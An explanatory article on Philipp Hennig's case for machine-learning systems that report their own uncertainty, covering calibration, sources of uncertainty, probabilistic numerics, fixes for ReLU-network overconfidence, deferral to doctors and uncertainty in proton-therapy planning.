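# Philipp Hennig's case for AI systems that report their own uncertainty

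## Who Philipp Hennig is and what uncertainty means in machine learning

Philipp Hennig is Professor for the Methods of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany, and has co-directed the Tübingen AI Center with Matthias Bethge since July 2025. In machine learning, a program fits a model to data instead of following rules written in advance. Nearly all of today's AI relies on it. Hennig specialises in the algorithms that do the fitting. With colleagues in several countries, he helped establish probabilistic numerics, a field that designs such algorithms to return both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. He argues that a learning system should track how imprecise its answers are, whether the imprecision comes from limited data or limited computation.

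### From physics to the Tübingen chair

Hennig studied physics in Heidelberg and at Imperial College London, then took his doctorate at Cambridge in David MacKay's group, according to the University of Tübingen's biographical page, *Prof. Dr. Philipp Hennig*. TU Darmstadt's early profile, *Philipp Hennig*, says he simulated electrons in a scanning electron microscope for his Diplom thesis, roughly equivalent to a master's thesis. He describes how this work led him to MacKay in a 2023 podcast interview on Metacast, *#88 Bridging Computation & Inference in Artificial Intelligent Systems, with Philipp Hennig*. The simulation produced lots of random numbers, and his way of handling them struck him as very wasteful. He stumbled over a textbook by MacKay, was thrilled by it, and contacted MacKay to ask whether he needed doctoral students.

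He had almost no statistical training when he began the doctorate, and says he didn't know what a p-value was (the standard measure in classical statistics of how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect). So he learned Bayesian reasoning first, and came to classical statistics with some suspicion.

In 2011 he moved to Tübingen to join Bernhard Schölkopf's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he learned about statistical learning theory, the study of how well a learning method will do on new data. He led his own group on probabilistic numerics from 2015 and became a full professor at the university in May 2018, according to the institute's *Computation is Inference*. He takes the word "methods" in the name of his chair to mean the algorithms that run inside the machine. A human designer supplies the model, and the data come from the world. The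 machine's part is the learning itself, a calculation usually so large that the computer can only estimate the result.

Hennig sets out this programme most fully in *Probabilistic Numerics*, a textbook published by Cambridge University Press in 2022. He wrote it with Michael Osborne, a professor at Oxford, and Hans Kersting, then a postdoctoral researcher in Paris. It is written for master's and doctoral students and researchers.

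### The public record

Hennig's views are scattered across material aimed mostly at other researchers. The podcast is 72 minutes long, and its listeners mostly use Bayesian statistics already. Stojic (2020), in *Seminar*, gives the abstract of a talk that opens with the question of whether listeners have ever wondered "why you're not using BFGS to train your deep network". BFGS is an optimisation method from the 1970s, and few people outside the field will have asked themselves this. The abstract of a talk in Copenhagen on 16 October 2024, in the AI Centre's *ELLIS Guest Talk* (2024), is pitched at much the same level.

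*Die Black Box hat ausgedient* (roughly, "the black box has had its day"; Rauch, 2019) is a portrait of Hennig for general readers in the university's magazine. It sets his work against a widespread unease about machines that people understand less and less even as they use them more. The soil scientist Thomas Scholten, who also appears in the article, had worked with neural networks for some 15 years and found their results good, but he could hardly look inside them. Hennig asks in the article how humans can help the computer to improve.

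The sources also include institutional notices, such as Cyber Valley's *AI researcher Philipp Hennig receives ERC Consolidator Grant* and the Tübingen AI Center's announcement of his directorship. The announcement quotes him on AI in general, which he says plays "a central, but not always a positive role" in the most important challenges of the time. Only the quoted sentences in such notices are his. The technical papers have several authors, so their claims are not his alone. The sources cover in detail how an algorithm should represent its own error, but they contain much less about AI and society.

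### Prior and posterior

A hospital might use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to label photographs of moles as harmless or malignant. All figures given here for this classifier are hypothetical.

Before anyone looks at a particular photograph there is already something to go on. Perhaps 1 mole in 100 among the hospital's patients is malignant. That 1% is the prior, the probability of an answer before the evidence comes in. Now suppose that the mole has an irregular border, a feature of 90% of malignant moles and 9% of harmless ones. The rules of probability give

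0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09.

The top line is the share of all moles that are both malignant and irregular, and the bottom line is the share of all moles that are irregular. The result, about 9%, is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Bayesian inference is this step from prior and evidence to posterior.

In a specialist clinic where 20 moles in 100 are malignant, the same irregular border gives a posterior of 71%. The result depends heavily on the prior, which somebody has to choose. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) acknowledge a continuing debate about how to choose and validate prior assumptions, but add that hardly anyone questions using probability to express uncertainty.

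The example above had a single unknown, but a modern image classifier is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Exact Bayesian inference over all of them takes far too much computation, so Bayesian deep learning methods approximate it. Ordinary training skips this inference and produces one set of weights, which the network uses to turn each photograph into a percentage. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the percentage behaves like the posterior it resembles.

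### Calibration, and why a test score does not show it

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers that a calibrated classifier gives with 90% confidence are correct. A classifier is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy.

Developers usually judge an image classifier by its accuracy on a test set of labelled photographs that they kept out of training. Suppose three classifiers give identical labels to 1,000 test photographs, and 900 of the labels are right. All three score 90%, and they differ only in the confidence that comes with each label.

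| Classifier | Stated confidence | Errors to expect from that confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every photograph | 100 | 100 |
| B | 99% on every photograph | 10 | 100 |
| C | 99% on 800 photographs, 54% on the other 200 | 8 and 92 | 8 and 92 |

A and C are calibrated. B is badly overconfident, making ten times as many errors as its percentages imply. The test score doesn't show this because accuracy depends only on the labels, not the percentages.

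The difference matters if the hospital, for instance, has a dermatologist review every case with a confidence below 95%. With classifier C, the dermatologist reviews 200 photographs, including 92 of the 100 mistakes. With B, the dermatologist reviews none. A is calibrated, but it sends all 1,000 cases to the dermatologist and so saves no work. Calibration alone is therefore not enough to make a classifier useful. In a population where 1 mole in 100 is malignant, a program that ignored the photograph and always returned "1% malignant" would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell malignant moles from benign ones.

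Developers can measure calibration on a test set by comparing the recorded confidences with the outcomes. The result holds for photographs like those in the test set, but it may not hold at another hospital with a different camera.

We shouldn't expect an uncertainty estimate to equal the error, because if we knew the exact error, we could subtract it from the original estimate and get the perfect answer. Hennig makes this point about numerical algorithms in the Metacast episode, but it also applies to other numerical estimates. At best, an uncertainty estimate meaningfully describes how large the error is likely to be.

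### Where the doubt comes from

A confidence of 54% can have different causes, and what would help depends on the cause. Sometimes the hospital needs a better kind of image, sometimes it needs more images or another model, and sometimes the computer needs to run for longer.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Two moles may look the same in a photograph although only one is malignant, or two dermatologists may have labelled the same picture differently. More photographs of the same sort do not reduce this uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every label for every input.

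A new kind of measurement might reduce uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot. Christian Henning, a different researcher from Philipp Hennig, gives an example from factory inspection in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). A model may be unable to tell dust from an impurity in camera images, however many labelled pictures it learns from, but a worker can pick up the part and inspect it from another side. Henning also gives the example of a coin flip, where 50/50 is the best available forecast unless the throw is measured. Given those measurements, physics determines how the coin lands, and the remaining uncertainty is ignorance of the physics, which data can remove. Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance therefore depends on what someone has chosen to measure.

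Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more information can reduce. For example, if the training set has only a dozen photographs of moles on very dark skin, many different sets of weights fit them equally well but give different predictions for the next such patient. More photographs would narrow those differences.

A wrong model is a worse form of ignorance than scarce data. The mole classifier divides 100% between "harmless" and "malignant", and it will do the same with a photograph of a tattoo or of a skin disease outside its categories. Training it on more moles will not fix this and may make it worse, since the posterior then tightens around the best of the wrong answers. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts this case in a separate category, for which different fields use names such as ontological, model-form or Knightian uncertainty, and keeps "epistemic" for unknown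 quantities inside the chosen model. The distinction is useful because scarce data normally produces a wide posterior, whereas a wrong model need not show up in the posterior at all.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work by researchers who doubt that noise and ignorance can be cleanly separated in high-capacity models. *Position* (2025) argues that existing methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete and identifies five sources of that uncertainty, including approximation error, limited data and the training procedure.

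That last item comes close to Hennig's main concern, unfinished computation. To train the mole classifier, a computer searches for weights that produce few mistakes on, say, a million photographs. No formula gives these weights, so the computer approaches them in small steps. It works out the direction of each step from a random handful of photographs, because using the full million every time would take too much computation. Hennig says in the podcast that the randomness in these steps can outweigh the signal, and that training this way never settles completely. At some point somebody stops it. A second run with the same data and network design, but with the photographs in a different order, ends with different weights and may change the label of a borderline mole.

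Computational uncertainty, in Hennig's sense, is doubt about how far the computer's result is from the exact answer. Hennig and colleagues use probabilities to describe this doubt, even though the exact answer is fixed, because probability theory does not depend on randomness and also covers doubt that arises "solely from missing information". Their simplest case is the area under a curve. An exact answer would in principle require the height of the curve at infinitely many points, but the computer has evaluated only finitely many. On this view, the uncertainty from unfinished computation is another kind of epistemic uncertainty, which computing time reduces but new data do not.

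How much computational error matters relative to other sources of uncertainty varies from task to task. According to the abstract of the Copenhagen talk, in the AI Centre announcement, it interacts with the error from finite data and "sometimes dominates" it. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022), which Hennig co-wrote, shows how to account for both together in Gaussian processes, models that assign probabilities to whole functions. Exact inference with these models takes too much computation on large datasets, so people approximate, and they usually report the approximate posterior as though the approximation had added no error. The paper's methods return a combined uncertainty that splits into a mathematical part, which would remain even with exact inference, and a part due to limited computation. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues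 prove that the combined variance is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error between the method's estimate and the function it is trying to recover. The proof is for Gaussian processes and does not cover a neural network that sorts photographs of moles.

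## Hennig's argument that a computer should track its own imprecision

Hennig makes this argument in pieces, in talks and short articles spread over several years. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Learning is computation. In the 2023 Metacast interview, an episode of the podcast Learning Bayesian Statistics, Hennig says that a machine learns by solving a numerical problem. He had already made the comparison from the other side in 2019, when Rauch quoted him in the magazine portrait: standard calculation methods and learning machines both "estimate an unknown quantity from data".
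2. The computer can only estimate the answer. Hennig (2017), in *Computing with Uncertainty*, a yearbook article for the Max Planck Society, describes the quantities that machine learning needs as "fundamentally incomputable".
3. Data and computing power are both finite, and both limits cause errors. In the abstract of a talk for the company Secondmind on 24 September 2020, which Stojic (2020) posted as *Computation under uncertainty*, Hennig blames "the incompleteness of data and its overabundance". Too little data leaves the answer open, and too much forces the computer to work with samples.
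4. One language, probability, should describe both errors. Hennig argues in the same abstract that probabilistic reasoning must become central to the computing itself wherever data are part of the task. He repeats the point in the podcast.
5. The computer should therefore record, while it works, which parts of a question it has answered and how well. This comes from Cyber Valley's 2024 notice on ANUBIS, his project funded by the European Research Council, and the wording is the institution's. The record is itself a calculation, so it has to be simpler than the one it describes.

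The podcast's published transcript is machine-generated and contains errors such as "vision" for "Bayesian", so it is a better guide to what Hennig meant than to his exact words.

The step in Hennig's argument that most needs defending is using probability to describe a fixed number. The *Introduction* to the 2022 textbook traces the idea to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who in 1896 considered the sixth decimal of a number in a table of logarithms. Before anyone looks, the probability that it is a 6 is 1/10, even though anyone could work it out. Most mathematicians seem to have disliked the idea. Hennig is fond of this sort of history. In January 2019 he spoke at Science Notes, a Tübingen series that mixes short science talks with electronic music, where, according to Rauch, he projected portraits of Laplace and Gauss under disco lights.

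Numerical analysts, the mathematicians who study such calculations, already estimate errors without probability. They prove how fast a method's error shrinks as it takes more steps, usually up to an unknown constant, and their programs monitor the error during a run. Hennig and colleagues acknowledged this in 2015 but objected that these run-time estimates are informal and local. A program uses them to adjust its own settings or to stop, but typically can't pass them to the next program as a measure of how wrong its answer may be. Probability would give all the programs in a chain a common format for reporting error.

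### How a calculation becomes an inference

Hennig likes to show visitors a curve with three peaks. Its formula is simple, but no formula gives the area underneath. The 2015 paper by Hennig and colleagues uses a curve of this kind, f(x) = exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), between −3 and 3.

The trapezoid rule computes the height of a curve at regular points, joins the points with straight lines and adds up the area below. It returns one number. The probabilistic version starts with a prior over curves, a Gaussian process that favours continuous but jagged ones. It then computes the same heights and rules out every curve that doesn't pass through them. The remaining curves differ between the points, so they enclose different areas, which gives a bell-shaped posterior for the area. The centre of this posterior is exactly the trapezoid rule's answer, and its width is the uncertainty estimate.

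Hennig and others have found similar priors hidden in other classic algorithms, including BFGS and the Runge–Kutta methods, the standard tools for solving differential equations. He says in the podcast that these priors tend to be very broad, because the inventor of an algorithm wants it to work for nearly everyone. The classic methods also assume that every number the chip produces is exact, which is false for the noisy steps of neural-network training. Once this assumption is explicit, a designer can replace it with one that allows for noise in the values.

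The width of the posterior depends on the prior, as the 2015 experiment shows. With the jagged prior, using ten times as many points makes the error bar about ten times narrower. But the three-peaked curve is smooth, and on smooth curves the trapezoid rule's actual error falls about a hundredfold, so the error bar is much too wide. A prior that assumes smoothness gave faster and better-calibrated results. When Hennig and colleagues tried both priors on a jagged curve, the jagged prior was well calibrated and the smooth one was strongly overconfident. An algorithm can therefore follow the rules of probability perfectly and still report an error bar that is far too narrow.

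### What the uncertainty is for

Hennig says in the podcast that people soon find they need to use the uncertainty as well as plot it. One use is deciding what to compute next. A numerical algorithm makes this decision repeatedly, based on what it has computed so far, so he calls such algorithms agents. The textbook defines an agent as something that takes actions to achieve its goals, which is broad enough to include a routine whose only goal is an accurate integral.

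Hennig and colleagues tested this on an astronomy problem. They wanted to compute how well a model with two planets explained simulated measurements of a star's motion, of the kind the Gaia satellite collects. This meant integrating over 19 unknown quantities. Their algorithm evaluated the function where that would most reduce its uncertainty about the integral. It reached a given precision in much less running time than methods that choose points at random. It also used the knowledge that the function is never negative, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the points well.

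The same idea works for physical experiments. Hennig and the engineer Sebastian Trimpe had a robot called Apollo learn to balance a pole on its hand. Rauch reports that for each trial, Hennig asked how much the next experiment would reveal about how to reach the best setting. In the podcast, Hennig adds that an algorithm could also choose which data to load from disk, a problem that researchers were only beginning to work on in 2023.

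Another use is deciding when to stop. Hennig says that people often run Runge–Kutta methods to a precision of 10⁻¹³, on problems whose inputs are nowhere near that precise. Suppose the data behind a forecast cause a typical error of 1, and the unfinished calculation adds a typical error of 0.1. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

√(1² + 0.1²) = √1.01 ≈ 1.005.

The table shows what more computing would buy, for a method whose error falls in proportion to the number of steps.

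| Steps | Numerical error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.414 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00005 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 cuts the total error by 29%. The next 900 steps cut it by only half a percent, so someone who wants a better forecast should spend the money on data instead. This reasoning holds only if the program's estimate of its numerical error, 0.1, is about right. If the real numerical error is 2, the total is about 2.24, and stopping at 100 steps was a mistake. The errors also have to be independent. If both push the forecast in the same direction, they can add up to 1.1.

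Finally, an algorithm can pass its uncertainty on to later computations. Hennig and colleagues described a machine that fits a model to observations, predicts what will happen next and chooses an action. Each stage needs its own numerical method. In ordinary software, each method receives a single number, adds its own error and passes on another single number. If the methods exchanged probability distributions instead, the machine could work out which stage contributes most to the final error and give that stage more computing time. In 2015 they called this application promising "if distant".

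### The epidemic example

Hennig's fullest example in the podcast is the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities have a series of infection counts and want to predict how the curve will continue. A purely statistical method can draw a line through the counts, but it extrapolates badly because it contains no information about how a disease spreads.

A differential equation does contain this. The textbook SIR model divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

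dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I.

The first term represents new infections and the second represents recoveries. The contact rate β reflects how often people meet and how easily they infect each other, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. A standard solver quickly computes a curve from the equation, but it doesn't use the infection counts. Nobody knows β either, because it varies with lockdowns and people's behaviour.

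The usual remedy is to guess how β changed over time, run the solver, compare its curve with the counts, adjust the guess and repeat. Hennig compares this to wrapping duct tape around the two tools. The process wastes computation, and someone has to keep checking that the adjustments are neither too big nor too small.

His alternative goes forward through the period once. The program keeps a running estimate of S, I, R and β, with an uncertainty for each that grows as it moves forward in time. At chosen moments it updates the estimates using the differential equation, which requires the rate of change of I to match the right-hand side. When it reaches a day with an infection count, it updates them using that count, which it treats as I plus some noise. Both steps are the same kind of Bayesian update, and a standard tracking algorithm called a Kalman filter can carry them out. A second pass,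 backwards through time, uses later counts to improve the earlier estimates.

The program can learn a contact rate that nobody measured. Suppose, for illustration, that almost everyone is still susceptible, 10% of infectious people recover each day, and infections grow by 10% a day. The equation then holds only if β is about 0.2. If infections stop growing after a lockdown, β must have fallen to about 0.1.

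Hennig presented the method with Jonathan Schmidt and Nicholas Krämer at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. He says it runs much faster than the usual loop. Its uncertainty estimate accounts for the finite data, the unknown contact rate and the program checking the equation at only some points in time. The solver doesn't need to be extremely precise, as long as its error is small compared with the error in the counts.

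The result is still approximate, because the equation multiplies unknown quantities together and the filter replaces it with a simpler, linear one at each step. It would be a more serious problem if the authorities detected only half of all infections and the model treated the counts as complete. The program could then return a narrow range around the wrong number.

### What Hennig concedes

Hennig acknowledges in the podcast that it is very hard to prove anything about calibration on real-world data, because any proof has to assume that the model is in some sense correct. For a Gaussian process, for example, one has to assume that the true function fits the model's assumptions.

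Hennig thinks the situation is better for a pure calculation, because the whole task is written in a programming language. To find the area under a curve, a program could in principle inspect the curve's code, check how smooth the curve is and choose the prior accordingly. For differential equations that are smooth enough, he says, researchers can show that the uncertainty estimate is a kind of worst-case bound on the numerical error, up to a constant that the program estimates as it runs. This is weaker than calibration in the everyday sense, because a worst-case bound can be far too wide most of the time. As section 1 explained, no estimate can equal the error either.

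This advantage applies to only part of the epidemic example. Researchers can check how accurately the program solves the SIR equation, but they can't check from the code whether the equation describes the epidemic or whether the counts are complete. Combining both kinds of error in one distribution is convenient, but the result is only as trustworthy as the assumptions about the outside world. Those assumptions matter a great deal for an AI system that learns mainly from data.

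Computing time also limits how fully an algorithm can track its own imprecision. According to Hennig, an algorithm that accounted for every source of imprecision would usually be far slower than the one people already use, and they wouldn't accept it. His group therefore gives up some accuracy in the uncertainty estimate to save computing time. It stays close to the classic methods and describes almost everything with Gaussian distributions, which turn Bayesian inference into sums and products that computers do quickly. He says some colleagues, particularly in the UK, try to calibrate the uncertainty more exactly, which usually takes longer to compute.

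By 2023 this had worked fairly well for differential equations. Hennig says Krämer's software was typically faster than the solvers in SciPy, a widely used scientific library, and nearly as fast as the best classic solvers written in the same framework. Linear algebra was harder, because programmers have spent decades optimising the existing routines.

Deep learning was further behind. Hennig says in the podcast that the people who train even the largest neural networks understand very little about how and why training proceeds as it does, or whether it is wasteful. He attributes this to missing mathematical tools, not a lack of interest. His remark is about the training procedure, and he doesn't claim that the finished networks are dangerous or that their answers are wrong. He says newer tools now give researchers a way to treat deep learning probabilistically, including Laplace approximations,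 which fit a Gaussian around a trained network's weights. But his worked examples are integrals and differential equations, where the task is much easier to write down and check.

### Reliability or efficiency

The 2017 yearbook article gives two reasons for returning an uncertainty with each result: more flexible use of computing resources and more reliable intelligent systems. Hennig also mentions "more reliable algorithms" in the Secondmind abstract, but most of the detail elsewhere is about saving computation.

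In the magazine portrait, Hennig explains that a computer can finish earlier if people tell it what they already know, for instance that a curve never goes below zero. The portrait's main success story is his collaboration with the German Cancer Research Center, which cut the computing time for radiotherapy planning by a factor of about 1,000. Rauch credits better code, expert knowledge and mathematical tricks, and doesn't mention uncertainty estimates. The textbook's introduction opens with the price of computing and its carbon emissions. The ANUBIS project is about managing computing time and data, although Hennig also says in the notice that researchers must quantify the uncertainty of information from different sources. An earlier grant also aimed to make numerical algorithms more efficient, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *precise imprecision*.

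The two aims overlap, since a program can safely stop early only if its error estimate is reliable. But a program can use that estimate to save computing time without showing it to anyone. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs an error estimate for the whole diagnosis, including errors in the data and the model.

The clearest medical case for reliability also comes from radiotherapy. In the institute's status report for 2010–2015, Hennig and colleagues describe carrying physical uncertainties through the treatment-planning calculation to lower patients' risk of complications. Here the uncertainty changes the treatment plan rather than just shortening the calculation.

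On the web page of Hennig's former group, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains that numerical methods work on some tasks and fail on others, and "do not always 'notice' the difference". This is the nearest equivalent to a common slogan among supporters of uncertainty estimates, that AI systems should "know what they don't know", which Hennig doesn't use in the podcast, the magazine portrait or the talk abstracts. The University of Tübingen says on his chair's German page that methods that report their uncertainty can usefully monitor their own reliability and estimate how much they contribute to the error of a longer calculation.

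Hennig also works on uncertainty in models of the outside world. The University of Tübingen's *Managing Uncertainty* describes a research area of the Tübingen machine-learning cluster that he coordinates with Philipp Berens. Its researchers want to separate uncertainty about data, predictions, parameters and models, calibrate their estimates of it, and use those estimates to choose new experiments. The tools are meant for large scientific models, whose users can often take another measurement.

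## Whether uncertainty estimates make AI systems more reliable

Hennig's worked examples are mostly numerical calculations, but his group has also studied the confidence of neural networks. Its best-known result on that subject concerns ReLU networks, long among the most widely used kinds. In 2019 Matthias Hein, a colleague in Tübingen, and two co-authors proved that such a classifier makes predictions with almost complete confidence on inputs far enough from its training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig looked for a remedy that takes little computation.

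### Why confidence grows far from the data

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive sums, the network's output score is a linear function of the input, like a straight line on a graph. A finite network divides the possible inputs into finitely many of these linear regions, so the outermost ones extend forever.

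If we multiply all the pixel values in a photograph by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters an outermost region and stays there. From then on, the score changes linearly with the factor. In a two-class classifier, the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 4 gives 98%, and a score of 20 leaves a stated error probability of about two in a billion. Since the score keeps growing, the confidence approaches 100%, although the training data contained nothing like this input.

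### How a Gaussian over the weights limits it

Many sets of weights fit the training data, but their scores differ more for inputs farther from that data. Ordinary training keeps only one set, so it loses the information about how much the scores differ.

The Laplace approximation recovers some of it after training. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the centre. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it hardly changes. Each input then has a range of scores with a mean m and a variance v, and averaging the probability over that range gives approximately σ(z), where

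z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

With a mean score of 20 and a variance of 400, √(1 + π × variance / 8) is about 12.6. Dividing the mean by this square root gives a z of about 1.59, which lowers the confidence from near-certainty to about 83%. If the input moves ten times further out, the mean rises to 200 and the variance to 40,000, but the confidence stays at about 83% because the mean and the square root now grow at the same rate.

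Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a cap exists for two-class networks, even if the Gaussian covers only the weights of the last layer. This formula also never changes the predicted label, since a score of zero stays at zero. But 83% confidence is still much too high for an input unlike anything in the training data, where 50% would be appropriate.

The same three researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, dealt with the remaining overconfidence in a 2021 paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They add a Gaussian process that behaves like infinitely many extra ReLU units. It leaves the mean score unchanged and adds almost no variance near the data, but its variance grows with the cube of the distance. The square root of the variance therefore grows faster than the mean score, and the confidence falls towards an even split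 between the classes. Their proof covers any number of classes. The table continues the example, assuming that the extension adds a variance of 100 in the first row.

| Distance | Mean score | One set of weights | Gaussian over weights | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | almost 100% | 83% | 81% |
| 10 | 200 | almost 100% | 83% | 70% |
| 100 | 2,000 | almost 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | almost 100% | 83% | 53% |

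### What the experiments found

Both papers tested small image classifiers on standard datasets of the time, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of objects and animals). For the two-class tests in 2020, the researchers picked the two classes in each dataset that were hardest to tell apart, then showed the networks 2,000 images of random noise with the pixel values multiplied by 100. On the CIFAR-10 pair, the ordinary network's average confidence when classifying the noise was 98.9%, compared with 50.6% for the network with a last-layer Laplace approximation.

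Average confidence on the real test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The labels were the same as before, so if the network was right about, say, 90% of these images, it had become underconfident.

The results with more classes were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method lowered confidence on noise far from the training data to 17.4%, close to the ideal 10%. On MNIST, it left confidence at 99.9%, and only an approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, lowered it to 55.6%.

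A more realistic test than noise with enormous pixel values was to show house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last-layer method cut average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the ordinary network was already less confident about house numbers than about familiar images. The chance that a random familiar image got a higher confidence than a random house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

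The 2021 extension was better at detecting unfamiliar images than the Laplace approximation alone. With the detector's true positive rate fixed at 95%, the extension reduced the false positive rate from 24.8% to 3.6% on MNIST and from 29.8% to 24.2% on CIFAR-10. These results come from a version tuned on synthetic noise images, and that tuning made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse.

These results are encouraging but limited for the hospital's mole classifier. A photograph of a tattoo has ordinary pixel values, so the proofs about distant inputs don't guarantee that the classifier will report low confidence on it, and the hospital would have to test that case.

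### When to refer a case to a doctor

Hennig and 24 co-authors made a broader case in their 2024 paper "Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI". They argue that reliable uncertainty estimates make safety-critical systems safer to deploy, because a system can defer to a human expert when its uncertainty is high. They also argue that Bayesian methods help when some errors are more serious than others, and call Bayesian deep learning "a crucial building block for more mature AI". They cite earlier studies but don't run a test of their own.

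The benefit of abstaining depends on the losses from errors and referrals. Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 5, including the doctor's time and any mistakes the doctor makes. If the probability of error is p, the average loss from acting alone is 100p. The system should therefore act alone only when p is below 5%, which corresponds to the 95% confidence threshold from section 1. This rule gives very different results for the three classifiers in that section, even though they assigned identical labels to 1,000 photographs.

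| Classifier | Cases decided alone | Errors among them | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 90% confident) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| B (always 99% confident) | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| C (99% or 54% confident) | 800 | 8 | 200 | 1,800 |

The overconfident classifier B costs twice as much as sending every patient to the doctor. C saves a lot of money, but only while its percentages are right. Suppose the hospital buys a new camera, and 6% of C's "99%" answers are now wrong. C still decides 800 cases alone and makes 48 errors, which cost 4,800. With the 200 referrals, the total is 5,800, so the hospital would do better to switch C off and send every patient to the doctor. At a 3% error rate, C would cost more than before, but letting it decide those 800 cases alone would still be cheaper than referring them.

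Underconfidence also costs money. If a system reports an error probability of 8% when the true figure is 1%, it refers the patient at a cost of 5, whereas acting alone would have cost 1 on average.

A single threshold is too crude if one kind of error is worse than the other. If a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1,000 and an unnecessary removal as a loss of 20, the system should call a mole harmless only if the probability of cancer is below 0.5%. It can call a mole malignant if the probability that it is harmless is below 25%. Small errors in the stated probability therefore matter much more when the system calls a mole harmless.

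### A medical case: proton therapy

Hennig's work with the German Cancer Research Center applies uncertainty estimates to proton radiotherapy, using a physical model instead of a neural network. Protons release much of their energy near the end of their path, so a small error in the patient's position or the beam's range can move the dose away from the tumour.

In radiotherapy with photons, planners allow for such errors by treating a margin around the tumour. *A Review of the Robust Optimization Process and Advances with Monte Carlo* explains that margins work for photons because the errors have fairly little effect on the dose, but that they don't work well for protons. Planners can instead check a proton plan against a fixed list of possible errors. *Enhancing accuracy in proton therapy* describes head and neck plans optimised for 28 scenarios, which combined shifts of 3 mm with range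 errors of 3% in either direction.

A fixed list doesn't show how likely a plan is to fail. Wahl, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *Analytical probabilistic modeling of dose-volume histograms*, calculate this with formulas. They carry probability distributions for the position and range errors through the dose calculation to get a distribution for the share of a tumour or organ that receives at least a given dose. A planner could then require, for example, a 90% probability that the tumour receives 95% of the prescribed dose.

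They tested the method on data from three patients, with tumours in the head, near the spine and in the prostate, by comparing its results with simulated treatments containing random errors. About 90% of the calculated averages and standard deviations were within one percentage point of the simulated ones, measured as a share of the tumour's or organ's volume. The method treats doses as Gaussian, which allows impossible negative doses, and some probabilities near the extremes were off by as much as 0.2.

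The simulations assumed the same sizes of position and range error as the method did, so their agreement with it supports the calculation but can't show whether a hospital's own patients are misaligned by those amounts. The study also didn't measure whether patients did better. *Sparse probabilistic evaluation for treatment planning* (2026), which cites this work, is still a feasibility study.

### Objections to Bayesian deep learning

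Researchers discussed the weaknesses of Bayesian deep learning at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in November 2024. Fortuin, Khan and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* that Bayesian deep learning "frequently falls short of its potential in practical applications". Hennig attended but gave a talk about teaching, so the objections and replies below are other people's unless stated otherwise.

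The most obvious problem is the computation required. A full Gaussian over a billion weights needs a table with a billion times a billion entries. The 2024 position paper admits that if uncertainty estimates cost too much, the money may be better spent on a more accurate model. The usual reply is to treat only part of the network probabilistically. Eric Nalisnick said at Dagstuhl that his group had seen no empirical benefit from treating all of it that way. In the 2020 tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, the ordinary network processed the CIFAR-10 test images in 1.2 seconds, the last-layer method in 1.7 and the all-layer method in 151. But the last-layer method failed on the MNIST noise, while the all-layer method worked.

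Critics also ask where the priors come from. A single weight in a network has no meaning, so no doctor can say which values are plausible. Little evidence is available to correct a bad prior far from the training data, where users most need a warning. Some participants at Dagstuhl replied that people should choose priors over the functions a network can compute, which are easier to think about than weights. The 2021 extension does something similar by assuming that uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but its designers still had to tune how fast it grows. Daniel Roy suggested that much of the success of Bayesian methods may come from trying models and keeping those that work. On that view, it matters more that a prior passes tests than that someone can justify it in advance.

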